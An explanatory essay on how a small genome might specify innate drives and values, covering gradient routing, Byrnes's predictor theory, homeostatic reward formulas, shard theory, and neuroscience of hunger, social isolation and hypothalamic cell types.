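Normally, each training example can adjust connections throughout a network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues confined the adjustments from chosen examples to a chosen part of the network. They trained a language model with 303 million adjustable numbers. In 13 of its 20 layers, whenever the next word was "California", they let the model learn through only one of the many channels that carry information between layers. Afterwards that channel was strongly associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not treated specially. Turning up this channel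 made the model write about California.

The researchers did not have to search for the concept, because they had chosen where it would form. In another experiment, a simulated agent learned to walk to two kinds of squares, and labeling only 1% of the data was enough to separate the parts of the network responsible for each goal.

A brain might do something comparable by letting one patch of cortex learn more than others while an innate detector is active. Turner wrote that it isn't clear whether genes can or do direct learning in this way. Even if they can, they still need a way to label some of the examples. Labeling was easy for "California" because it is always the same word. For social standing, the brain would need an innate response to at least a few of its signs, such as a smile or an angry voice.

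### Direct and indirect access

Some of Turner's critics thought the disagreement was partly about words, since one person may call a method roundabout when another would call it direct specification. One argued that genes could obviously influence learned concepts through the body. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns to predict the bodily states those circuits produce. The thought of a stranger with a weapon can therefore set off the old fear response, although no gene specifies what a weapon is. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts. The critic's account seems convincing for danger, but it's harder to say which bodily state would stand for having a good reputation.

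Turner's claim holds up in a weaker form. Genes probably can't attach a reward directly to an abstract concept, but they can influence which concepts become rewarding if there is some cue to start from and a way for the brain to learn the rest. This limits what an innate drive can take as its input but not how many drives there can be, since each could respond to a different smell, shape or sound.

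It also doesn't show that the innate specification is short. When Turner calls the innate machinery "relatively simple", he means simpler than a built-in status detector, as training code is simpler than the network it produces. Getting around the obstacle also takes extra instructions. If people are born with a drive for social standing, a full description of that drive must include the cues that first trigger it, the part of the brain that learns from them, and perhaps the age at which this happens.

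## How could a few crude signals grow into adult values?

If genes gave the baker only rough cues and an ability to learn, something must connect her taste for sugar to her love of baking. One candidate is a very simple kind of learning, in which one group of brain cells learns to predict what another group is about to do.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone took Patel through Byrnes's account of how people come to fear spiders. Something small, dark and fast moves toward a child, and she flinches. Her genes supply everything needed for this, including a brainstem detector for such shapes, the flinch and a negative reward. She learns from the reward to avoid whatever led up to the flinch. But the detector is crude. Byrnes points out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) that it would also respond to a centipede, and would miss an odd-looking venomous spider that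 kept still. It can't respond when a friend tells her there is a spider on her back.

Byrnes attributes the wider fear to a trained predictor, which he calls a Thought Assessor. This is a circuit that receives signals from many cells in the cortex and learns to forecast one innate reaction, here the flinch, a fraction of a second ahead. In the simplest version, each connection that was active changes in proportion to the circuit's error:

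- New strength = old strength + learning rate × (actual reaction − forecast)

Suppose the child sees her first spider in the basement. The cells that represent spiders and those that represent the basement are both active when she flinches, so the connections from both get stronger. On later trips to the basement she sees no spider and doesn't flinch, so the forecast is too high and the basement connections weaken. The spider connections stay strong because she keeps flinching when she sees spiders. Her genes never had to identify the spider cells in advance, which was the difficulty that Turner and Sutskever raised.

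Patel asked how this could extend to a spoken warning, since the circuit has never had feedback on one. Marblestone answered that the predictor receives the cortex's concepts as input, not just blobs and movement. Once the child knows the word "spider", hearing it activates some of the same cells as seeing one, and the predictor responds to those cells.

| What happens | What is innate | What she has learned |
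|---|---|---|
| A fast, dark shape approaches and she flinches | The detector, the flinch and the negative reward | Nothing |
| She avoids the place where it happened | The negative reward | What tends to come before it |
| A motionless spider makes her tense | The predictor's link to the flinch circuit and its rule for learning | What spiders look like, and that flinches follow |
| The word "spider" makes her tense | Nothing further | The word and its meaning |

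Byrnes thinks the last of these reactions can persist even though a spider rarely follows the word. In his account, the forecast can trigger the reaction by itself, and the reaction then counts as evidence that the forecast was right. The brainstem can still override the forecast when its own sensory input contradicts it.

He also has to explain why the child doesn't come to fear whatever she was daydreaming about when the spider appeared. He suggests that the brainstem detector draws her eyes and thoughts to the spider, and that the predictor learns only while she is attending to what she sees. If so, genes have to specify when each predictor learns as well as what it predicts.

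The same process could produce friendlier reactions. In *Asterisk*, Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory of laughter, in which a circuit in the hypothalamus makes young animals laugh when they notice slight signs of danger but are otherwise safe. Tickling and peekaboo create this situation for a baby. A predictor that learned from such episodes could later trigger laughter at an awkward silence or a joke about somebody's blunder.

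Marblestone estimates that Byrnes's theory involves hundreds to thousands of predictors, each learning from its own innate signal. On this account, there are many innate signals, though they may be crude.

Byrnes thinks most of the relevant predictors are small clusters of cells in the amygdala, the lateral septum or the nucleus accumbens, all deep in the forebrain. He hasn't narrowed it down further, and he doesn't know whether they receive the reaction itself or an error signal. Fruit flies provide some indirect support for the idea that a brain can train many circuits on different signals. Even their small brains seem to do this, since their dopamine neurons, of about 20 kinds, send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body.

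Marblestone also cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman. It starts with an innate cue for one object setting another in motion, uses that cue to learn what hands look like, and then uses hands to work out where people are looking. The model makes it more believable that crude cues can start rich learning, but it isn't evidence that people have a spider predictor. Marblestone finds it hard to say what the next experiment on Byrnes's theory should be.

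### Rewards that depend on what the body lacks

A flinch is unpleasant whatever state the child is in, but the value of a drink depends on how thirsty she is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a formula for rewards of the second kind. They treat the state of the body, H, as a point whose coordinates (h₁, h₂ and so on) are quantities that the body regulates, such as glucose and temperature. Each has an ideal value, or set point (s₁, s₂ and so on). The drive D measures how far the body is from all of its set points together:

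- D(H) = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

If a meal changes the state of the body by K, its reward is the fall in that distance:

- r = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = m = 2, D is straight-line distance. Suppose the baker is short 3 units of energy and 4 units of water.

- Before she eats or drinks: √(3² + 4²) = 5
- After a meal that supplies 3 units of energy: √(0² + 4²) = 4, so the reward is 1
- After a drink that supplies 4 units of water instead: √(3² + 0²) = 3, so the reward is 2

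If the baker hadn't been thirsty, the meal would have been worth 3. Real needs compete in much the same way. Hunger inhibits sexual behavior, and a calcium shortage reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus. If the baker keeps eating until she is 3 units over her set point for energy, the distance rises from 4 back to 5, and the extra food has a reward of −1.

Straight-line distance wrongly makes a snack worth the same to an animal with a single need, however hungry it is. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make n larger than m. With n = 4 and m = 2, a one-unit snack is worth 5 to an animal that is 3 units short, but only 1 to an animal that is 1 unit short.

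They prove that an animal which maximizes its discounted total of these rewards also minimizes its discounted total distance from the set points. The proof requires later rewards to count for less. An animal 5 units from its set point earns 5 by going straight there. If it drifts out to 9 and then returns, it earns −4 + 9, which is also 5, so without discounting it would have no reason to avoid starving first. If the second reward counts for only nine tenths as much, the detour earns 4.1.

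The theory can also explain why animals prepare for needs they don't have yet. In one experiment, animals received alcohol after a distinctive cue every day. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the animals got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The same kind of learning makes secondary reinforcers such as money rewarding.

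Digestion is slow, so the brain needs an early estimate of what a meal will supply. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain bases this estimate on taste and smell. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but had no interest in a key that sent the same amount directly to their stomachs. On their account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to overestimate its benefits.

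*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews simulated agents and robots that learn from this kind of reward. Some simulated agents learned to coordinate their whole bodies simply because they had to move to get food. Dulberg and colleagues built an agent from several separate learners, each responsible for one need, that competed to choose its next action. This made the agent more efficient in complex environments.

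The reward function in these models is short. It consists of some set points, two exponents, and a table of what different tastes are likely to supply. It can be used to explain why the baker eats, but it doesn't explain why she bakes for her neighbors.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

An experiment with salt shows more directly how a drive can act on something an animal has learned. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. Whenever one lever appeared, a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to nibble the sugar lever and back away from the salt lever, sometimes as far as the opposite wall.

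After the rats had been through at least 50 rounds of training, the researchers gave them injections that mimic a sodium shortage, which they had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt water. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it at once, then sniffed and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They liked the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever was partly repellent to them again.

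Many models of reinforcement learning store a single value for each cue and move it a little toward each new outcome. The unpleasant squirts would have made the salt lever's value strongly negative, and it could have become positive only after the rats had tasted salt repeatedly in their new state. But they approached the lever before tasting any in that state, so a stored value can't fully explain what rats want. The experiment also counts against the simplest form of homeostatic learning, in which an animal learns a separate value for each combination of cue and bodily state, because the rats had never been short of sodium before.

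Keramati and Gutkin also sketch a version that could explain the result, in which the animal learns which taste a cue predicts and then works out the reward from its current state. If a rat's sodium is at the set point, a dose of 3 units moves it 3 units away, for a reward of −3. If the rat is 5 units short, the same dose cuts the distance from 5 to 2, for a reward of +3.

Byrnes has a similar explanation. One predictor forecasts whether something good or bad is about to happen, and another forecasts the taste of salt. The first forecasts something bad when the lever appears, but the hypothalamus combines the second forecast with the information that sodium is low, and overrides the first. Robinson and Berridge instead add a term, log κ, to the cue's learned value. κ is 1 in the state in which the animal learned about the cue, and grows when sodium is low. But the sugar lever became no more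 attractive, so κ would have to apply only to cues for salt. This explanation therefore also requires the rats to know what each lever predicts.

The effect may not be very general. In earlier experiments that relied on rats' memories of how rewarding an action had been, a new need for salt didn't change their behavior until they had tasted salt again. Robinson and Berridge think their result differed because the lever was a distinctive cue for the taste. They also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have helped make levers attractive to the rats. Salt is also an easier case than social standing, since the tongue can detect it.

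### Habits of wanting

Few human values reverse overnight, and people often act on them even when they have no obvious reward to expect. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, tries to explain how rewards can produce such lasting values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these episodes, the person has a "friendship shard" that influences decisions in situations like those where it formed.

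At first a shard is little more than a reflex, such as a toddler reaching for a juice carton. As the child learns more about the world, her juice shard can also favor plans, such as asking a parent to buy some. Several shards are often active at once, and Pope and Turner compare the way a plan emerges from them to bidding. At five in the morning, the baker's love of bread favors getting up, while her love of sleep favors staying in bed. She might choose a recipe that lets her prepare the dough the night before, because it satisfies both reasonably well.

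According to this theory, people mainly want things like bread, friends or sleep rather than reward itself, because rewards strengthened habits of thought directed at those things. That would help explain why most people don't try to stimulate their reward circuits directly, since nothing has ever reinforced the idea.

Pope and Turner expect the innate part to be modest. One of them agreed with a reader who took the theory to describe a general learning algorithm plus some evolved nudges toward things like friendship and eating when hungry. On that reading, human values differ from those of chimpanzees mainly because people have a larger capacity to learn and live in a different environment, while the nudges have hardly changed. They may be right that the innate part is modest, but this doesn't follow from shard theory, since shards could form around a thousand innate rewards as easily as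 around ten.

The salt experiment is hard to explain with the simplest form of the theory. Training had reinforced only avoidance of the salt lever, yet the rats approached it as soon as they needed salt. A shard would therefore have to depend on the body's current state as well as past rewards.

The pseudonymous writer ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, accepts that habits tied to a context resemble the findings of conditioning studies, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may spread a value beyond the situations in which it formed. The baker might read one book about factory farming and, within a week, change how she shops, cooks and votes. Another critic argued that people acquire most of their values through language, and that the demands of living in large groups shaped those values over many generations. In that case, a full record of one person's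 rewards would explain only part of what they care about.

### Caring about other people

Shard theory assumes that a friend's smile is rewarding. Byrnes tries to explain why in his work on social instincts. He starts with innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. He thinks they all activate a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). A trained predictor then extends the signal to people who aren't present, just as another predictor extends the flinch to the word "spider".

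The steering subsystem also needs some way to tell what the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that it uses a brief shift in attention. The feelings that a woman's cortex represents are normally her own. When she notices a friend, the signal draws her attention away from her bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Any feeling her cortex represents during that time is probably her idea of what the friend feels, and the steering subsystem can treat it that way.

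Byrnes proposes an innate "compassion / spite circuit" that makes it rewarding when people we like feel pleasure and when people we hate suffer misfortune. He thinks the same circuit makes people want admiration. In his account, it responds most strongly at moments such as when someone has just turned and made eye contact with us. The other person is usually thinking about us at those moments, so we get especially large rewards when somebody we like feels pleased while thinking about us.

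In two follow-up essays in November 2025, Byrnes named these drives "sympathy reward" and "approval reward". He uses sympathy reward to explain both compassion and dehumanization. If a stranger's suffering is unpleasant to witness, one way to escape the feeling is to stop seeing the stranger as a person. He uses approval reward to explain why people seek status, follow norms and enforce them. This drive would also account for the sting of Rita's remark about politics. Byrnes suspects that people have a separate drive to be feared, which leads some to seek dominance instead of prestige.

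The baker may get both kinds of reward when she gives away a loaf, because her neighbor is happy and also approves of her. Eventually her predictors might respond even when she is alone and only pictures the neighbor's face.

A recent simulation supports one part of this, that understanding another's needs isn't enough to make an agent care about them. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, put two agents on a row of five squares. One was stuck at the left end. The other could fetch food from the right end and eat it or carry it to its partner. Each agent was rewarded for keeping its energy near a set point, and a trial ended if either agent's energy strayed too far. Each agent displayed an "expression" that depended on its energy. The free agent learned from its own expressions how to read its partner's.

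When the free agent could read its partner's state but its own drive didn't depend on it, the pair lasted about 350 steps on average. Yoshida and Man then added the partner's drive, at half weight, to the free agent's own. Pairs lasted about 2,100 steps with this shared drive, and up to 2,800 if the free agent could also use its partner's state to choose its actions. Pairs with the shared drive still lasted more than 1,100 steps when the free agent hadn't learned to read expressions, which the researchers did not expect.

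The researchers wrote the shared drive into the reward function themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how evolution could have produced one. It does suggest that the extra term can be very short, provided the agent can learn to estimate what its partner needs.

Byrnes is much more confident about the detectors and predictors than about the social circuits, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". The version he posted in May 2026, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, still has "a sketch" in its subtitle. His best guess is that the signal for other people comes from a small group of cells toward the front of the hypothalamus. He suggests looking for these cells by locating the brainstem's face detector and tracing its outputs.

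### Goals that create their own rewards

Some psychologists think that goals often come first and rewards grow out of them, the reverse of the theories so far. Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield suggested in 2019 that people value an outcome by how much closer it brings them to goals they have set. Yoshida and colleagues mention money as an example. Someone who decides to save $10,000 has in effect created a new set point, and each deposit is rewarding because it brings them closer to it.

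Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that a person's choice of goal helps determine what counts as a reward. A runner who aims to finish a marathon in under four hours will be pleased with 3:59 and disappointed with 4:01, but an innate drive is unlikely to distinguish between those times.

The comparison with bodily needs is imperfect. If the homeostatic formula applied exactly, a saver who had reached her $10,000 target would find the next deposit unpleasant, just as the baker would find overeating unpleasant. Savers are more likely to raise the target. A complete theory of this kind would therefore have to explain how people choose goals and when they revise them.

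If the brain has a general rule that rewards progress toward any adopted goal, the rule might take very little information to specify. It could still make people value things that none of their ancestors encountered. A complete list of innate drives would then be less informative about adult values than one might hope.

Byrnes's theory allows such goals but makes them depend on drives. He thinks people keep a plan in mind only as long as the steering subsystem judges it favorably. The four-hour marathon would first have to appeal to something innate, perhaps the wish for approval. Juechems and Summerfield could accept that and still hold that the goal later produces rewards by itself. A runner who trains in secret and never tells anyone her time would behave the same way whether she was imagining other people's admiration or no longer needed it.

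## What does a single innate drive consist of?

The cells that make an animal hungry do much more than measure a shortage of energy, although "hunger" sounds like a single drive and Keramati and Gutkin's formula represents that shortage as one quantity among several.

In *Re SMTM*, Byrnes outlines the usual parts of a drive, using a full bladder as an example. Stretch receptors in the bladder send signals to a group of cells in the steering subsystem, and these cells have four kinds of output. The first acts directly on the body, perhaps by relaxing the bladder wall. The second produces a conscious feeling of needing to go. The third makes that feeling unpleasant and relief from it pleasant, and the fourth draws attention to it, making it hard to think about anything else. The person then looks for a bathroom, which is a learned behavior. Some drives may lack one or more of these parts.

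### Hunger in thirteen rules

Scientists have studied hunger more closely than most drives because of its connection with obesity. Much of their work concerns AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus. These cells release AgRP, which gives them their name, and neuropeptide Y (NPY). Both are neuropeptides, small proteins that brain cells use as signals. Neuropeptides can spread well beyond the nearest cells and last for minutes, which helps a small group of cells influence many parts of the brain. Graebner, Iyer and Carter (2015), in *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states*, note that some groups with such wide effects contain only 1,000 to 2,000 cells.

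According to *The role of epigenetics in hypothalamic energy balance control*, adult mice develop severe anorexia if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, and eat much more if researchers activate them. In plain language, the rules that these cells help to carry out look roughly like this:

1. If the stomach is empty and releasing the hormone ghrelin, increase hunger.
2. If the gut is full and releasing the hormone peptide YY, reduce hunger.
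3. If fat cells are releasing plenty of the hormone leptin, reduce hunger.
4. If the senses detect food, quiet the AgRP neurons within seconds.
5. Keep up the urge to eat for tens of minutes after that.
6. While hungry, feel an unpleasant sensation.
7. Find food more rewarding, especially familiar food.
8. Find some other things less rewarding.
9. If there is no food around, move about more.
10. Tolerate more pain.
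11. Spend less energy on keeping warm.
12. Hold back growth and fertility.
13. Respond less to insulin.

Byrnes lists the three hormones and the effects on feeling, pain and body heat. Graebner and colleagues add growth and fertility, while *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions* adds insulin and restlessness. Even thirteen rules don't cover the whole drive, because LibreTexts' *Neural Control of Feeding Behavior* also includes a stretched stomach and two more hormones among the body's signals of fullness.

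The fourth rule puzzled researchers because cells that go quiet before the first bite don't seem able to cause eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, used optogenetics, a technique that makes a chosen type of cell respond to light, to switch on AgRP neurons briefly before mice had access to food. The mice later ate eagerly, although the stimulation was over. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* traced this lasting effect to NPY. The same kind of stimulation didn't lead to eating in mice without NPY, but it did when NPY was restored in the AgRP neurons alone. Yet mice that lack the gene for either NPY or AgRP normally eat as much as other mice, so the drive as a whole doesn't depend on either gene.

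The rules about reward come partly from Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. Activating AgRP neurons did not by itself produce a sustained rise in dopamine, but food then triggered a larger dopamine response than usual, and cocaine a smaller one. The response to a new chocolate-flavored pellet was modest at first and grew once the mice had experience with it, so what counts as food under this rule partly depends on learning. Suppressing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared reduced how much the mice ate over the next half hour, but suppressing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute made no difference.

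Keramati and Gutkin's formula captures the main effect, that food is worth more to a hungry animal, but leaves out most of the other rules. Byrnes also doubts that the circuit contains a distinct set point, or a component that compares the body's current state with one. He still counts the circuit as feedback control in a broad sense.

### Business logic

Byrnes compares rules like these to "business logic", programmers' term for code that handles a business's particular requirements. His made-up example is a tax program that attaches two extra forms if a company is in California or Texas, and another if its ledger amount is $500,000 or more. A programmer has to write in each of these requirements, since no general principle would produce them. Code for managing memory, by contrast, is useful in almost any program. Byrnes likens the brain's learning algorithms to such general-purpose code,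 and thinks evolution put most of the brain's business logic in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026) makes the same comparison and applies it to swallowing. A circuit in the lower brainstem has to contract dozens of head muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. The review credits Byrnes with inspiring how it divides the brain, so it doesn't independently support his view.

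One reader of Byrnes's essay on the hypothalamus concluded that human instincts are probably built from few elements, such as simple shapes, hormones and sensory triggers. The reader suggested that someone might love a sport because it involves fast-moving objects and the smell of grass. The hunger circuit only partly supports this view, because most of its inputs are simple but it combines them in many rules, some of which have exceptions.

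Thirst shows why a rule like "drink when you are short of water" needs an exception for low sodium. Cells in the subfornical organ, which has no barrier between brain and blood, can sense when the blood is too concentrated. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes experiments in which stimulating one type of cell there made mice drink immediately. Such stimulation also seems to be unpleasant. *Anatomical Organization of the Rat Subfornical Organ* notes that a different type of cell there suppresses drinking. If an animal is short of sodium, drinking a lot of water could dilute its blood dangerously. *Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression* (Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit that quiets the thirst cells when sodium is low.

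Drives also affect one another. Wright, Li and colleagues gave 14 healthy people painful laser pulses, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast (*Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*, 2014). The participants' initial pain ratings were lower when they were hungry. Pain can also reduce appetite. Phua, Tan and colleagues activated a pain pathway in mice, which then ate less often and were less willing to work for food (*A distinct parabrachial–to–lateral hypothalamus circuit for motivational suppression of feeding by nociception*, 2021).

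Twenty drives with 13 rules each have 260 rules. If every drive also affected every other in its own way, the 190 pairs would add another 380, one for each direction of influence. Most pairs probably don't need a special rule, because drives can compete through a shared reward signal. The baker can weigh breakfast against another hour in bed without an inherited rule about beds. Even all 640 rules, at one line each, would take up a tiny fraction of the genome, though they would be far more than a few heuristics.

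### The need for company

Hunger might be unusually complicated because it regulates the body's energy supply, so it is useful to compare it with a social drive, much of which researchers have now mapped in mice. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult sisters that had shared a cage, housed each alone for up to five days, and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its sister. An hour together satisfied the need that had built up over five days.

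The researchers recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in social behavior, and found two groups of cells with opposite roles.

| | Isolation cells | Reunion cells |
|---|---|---|
| When they are active | While the mouse is alone | While it is back with its cagemate |
| Effect of activating them | Mice that already had company sought more contact | Isolated mice sought less contact when reunited |
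| Effect of silencing them | Isolated mice sought less contact when reunited | No increase in contact |
| Is activation pleasant? | No, mice avoided the place where it happened | Yes, mice preferred the place where it happened |

Most reunion cells are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation cells, so company can switch off the signal for loneliness. Silencing the reunion cells should have made mice seek more contact, but it didn't. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the cells, or that the brain has other ways to register that the mouse has had enough company.

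As with hunger, the isolation cells' different connections have different effects. When the researchers stimulated only the connections to the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant experiences, mice avoided the place where they were stimulated but ate and socialized as usual. Stimulating only the connections to the arcuate nucleus reduced eating and had no other measured effect. Isolation also activates cells that release oxytocin, and blocking oxytocin's effects during isolation made mice seek less contact afterwards. The drive therefore includes rules about feeling bad alone and seeking company, and at least one rule about appetite.

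To find out how a mouse knows that it has company, the researchers tested the senses one at a time. Blind mice reacted to isolation much as sighted mice of the same strain did, and mice that couldn't detect certain pheromones behaved normally. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider still behaved as though they had been alone. Touch did matter, since a drug that dulls it made reunited mice take longer to get enough contact, and mice bred without certain touch-sensitive nerve cells sought less contact after isolation.

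Soft cloth could even partly replace the missing company, much as a gosling can become attached to a boot. After a day alone, mice preferred a cloth-lined tunnel to a bare one. Isolated mice that ran through the cloth tunnel 30 times then sought less contact with other mice, but running through the bare tunnel 30 times had no such effect. In brain recordings, the cloth quieted more than 90% of the isolation cells and excited about 35% of the reunion cells.

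Touch is unlikely to be the only cue. The two groups of cells reacted differently to a reunion than to a pup or an unfamiliar female, even though the mice could touch them too. So familiarity may also matter, and a mouse has to learn who is familiar.

Genes also affect the strength of the drive. All six mouse strains sought more contact after isolation, but some reacted much more strongly than others. The cloth experiments worked in the most sensitive strain, but a less sensitive strain showed no preference for cloth. Liu and colleagues used only females, because isolated males tend to fight or mate when they meet other mice. Their results don't show whether males follow the same rules. People can find company in a phone call, so a human version of the drive would need other cues, or a way to learn them.

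### Shame and despair from an electrode

Researchers have mapped most of these circuits only in mice, where they can modify cells to control one type at a time. Evidence from people comes mainly from patients who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Electrodes are much less precise because they can affect many types of cell at once, as well as nerve fibers passing through the area.

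Parvizi, Veit and colleagues (2022) studied one patient with electrodes in 170 brain regions in *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus*. Stimulation near the ventromedial hypothalamus made the patient feel profound shame, sadness and fear. Tests with sham stimulation and different doses supported the finding. Stimulating this area in animals can cause attacks that look like rage, but the patient felt no anger, which is a reason to be careful about inferring human feelings from animal behavior. The pulses also produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of cortex, so the shame may have depended on learned associations there.

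The best-known case of despair caused by brain stimulation is that of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression, whom doctors described in 1999. Schildkrout writes in *Depression With an Uncommon Cause* that she became deeply depressed within five seconds of stimulation in the substantia nigra, part of the midbrain. When the doctors asked why she was crying, she said she no longer wished to live. The feeling went away within 90 seconds after the doctors turned off the current. They repeated the test twice with the same result, while sham stimulation had no effect. Stimulation only 2 millimeters away relieved her Parkinson's symptoms without affecting her mood.

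*The Quantitative Measurement of Reversible Acute Depression after Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* (Simmons and Dashtipour, 2015) adds the case of a 54-year-old man and discusses seven earlier cases, including hers. The electrode contacts responsible were in different places in and around the subthalamic nucleus, so the cases don't point to a single group of "despair cells". The man and the person who gave him a mood questionnaire also knew when the current was on. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) reports one more patient, who repeatedly felt intense fear during stimulation.

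Such reactions are far from typical. *Mapping autonomic, mood and cognitive effects of hypothalamic region deep brain stimulation* (Neudorfer, Elias and colleagues, 2021) cataloged 627 immediate responses to stimulation near the hypothalamus in 58 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. A fast heartbeat made up 31% of the responses and a feeling of warmth 25%. Fear occurred too, but most of the common responses were bodily.

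Electrical stimulation outside the steering subsystem can also produce complex social feelings. *Laser ablation of human guilt* (2021) describes a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy who had sudden attacks of guilt. At first she attributed them to things like fighting with friends or doing something wrong at school. Her doctors could bring on the same feeling by stimulating her amygdala or her hippocampus, which Byrnes places in the learning subsystem.

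## What does the variety of cell types in the hypothalamus and brainstem show?

Researchers have traced the circuits of only a few innate drives in detail, including hunger and the need for company, so nobody can count the drives by listing known circuits. A possible shortcut is to count types of neuron. In 2023, two teams sorted the cells of the mouse brain into about 5,000 types and found more types in the midbrain, hypothalamus and lower brainstem than in the much larger cortex. Byrnes assigns most of these regions to the steering subsystem. If each type exists to carry out some innate rule, the number of types should roughly indicate how many rules there are.

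### Sorting cells by gene activity

Nearly every cell in a mouse has the same DNA, but different cells use different genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, so counting the copies shows how active the gene is. Researchers cut a brain into small pieces, separate the cells or just their nuclei, and tag the RNA from each one with its own molecular barcode. A machine can then read the RNA of millions of cells together, because the barcodes show which cell each RNA molecule came from.

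The result is a long list of numbers for each cell, one per gene. Software puts cells with similar lists into the same cluster, and researchers generally treat the smallest clusters as cell types. This process doesn't preserve the cells' locations in the brain. To recover that information, researchers measure gene activity in thin slices of another brain and match the results to the clusters.

In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) sequenced about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of the cells in a mouse brain, and kept the 4 million with good enough data. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) independently sequenced nuclei from 55 mice. The two teams used different software but found similar numbers of cell types.

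| | Yao and colleagues | Langlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells or nuclei in the final data | 4.0 million | 4.4 million |
| Smallest clusters | 5,322 | 4,998 |
| Share of clusters that are neurons | 98% | 97% |
| Broader groups | 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes | 223 groups of neurons |
| Slices used to locate cells | 59 | 101 |

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, located the cell types in several more brains. The subclass locations in their map mostly match those in Yao's.

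Langlieb and colleagues compared regions by counting how many cell types account for 95% of the spots where they had identified a cell. The midbrain had the most by this measure, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which make up the lower brainstem. The periaqueductal gray, where a mouse's escape from a looming disk starts, was one of the most varied areas. By comparison, the team worked with only 42 types of excitatory neuron for the whole main sheet of the cortex. Most types were also very local. The team traced 60% of those it could locate to three or fewer of the brain's several hundred small structures.

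The human data are more limited but show the same pattern. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues published an atlas of the whole human brain based on millions of cells from about 100 tissue samples, as Axios reported in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023). They found 461 clusters, which they split further into 3,313, and the neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain were especially diverse. Earlier studies of particular cortical regions had found just over 100 types, according to BBC Science Focus. In 2025, John Tadross and colleagues mapped the human hypothalamus, which takes up less than 1% of the brain, and distinguished 452 types.

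People probably don't have fewer cell types than mice, even though fewer have been identified in humans. Siletti's team sequenced only about one in 50,000 of the cells in a human brain, compared with one in 20 for the mouse, so they could easily have missed rare types.

### Many copies or many designs

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who led the work on Langlieb's atlas, offered an explanation for this pattern in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. They compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types there, and describe the relationship as a power law:

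- Number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

The exponent a is well below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. With made-up values, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many cell types if a were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if a were 1.2.

In their view, the learning subsystem can work with few cell types because its learning rules are general. What a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on the signals it receives, so the same types of cell can process faces in one place and music in another. The hippocampus works similarly. *From genes to dynamics*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, gives the example of excitatory neurons in the hippocampus, many of which act as "place cells". Each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and no gene has to specify which spot.

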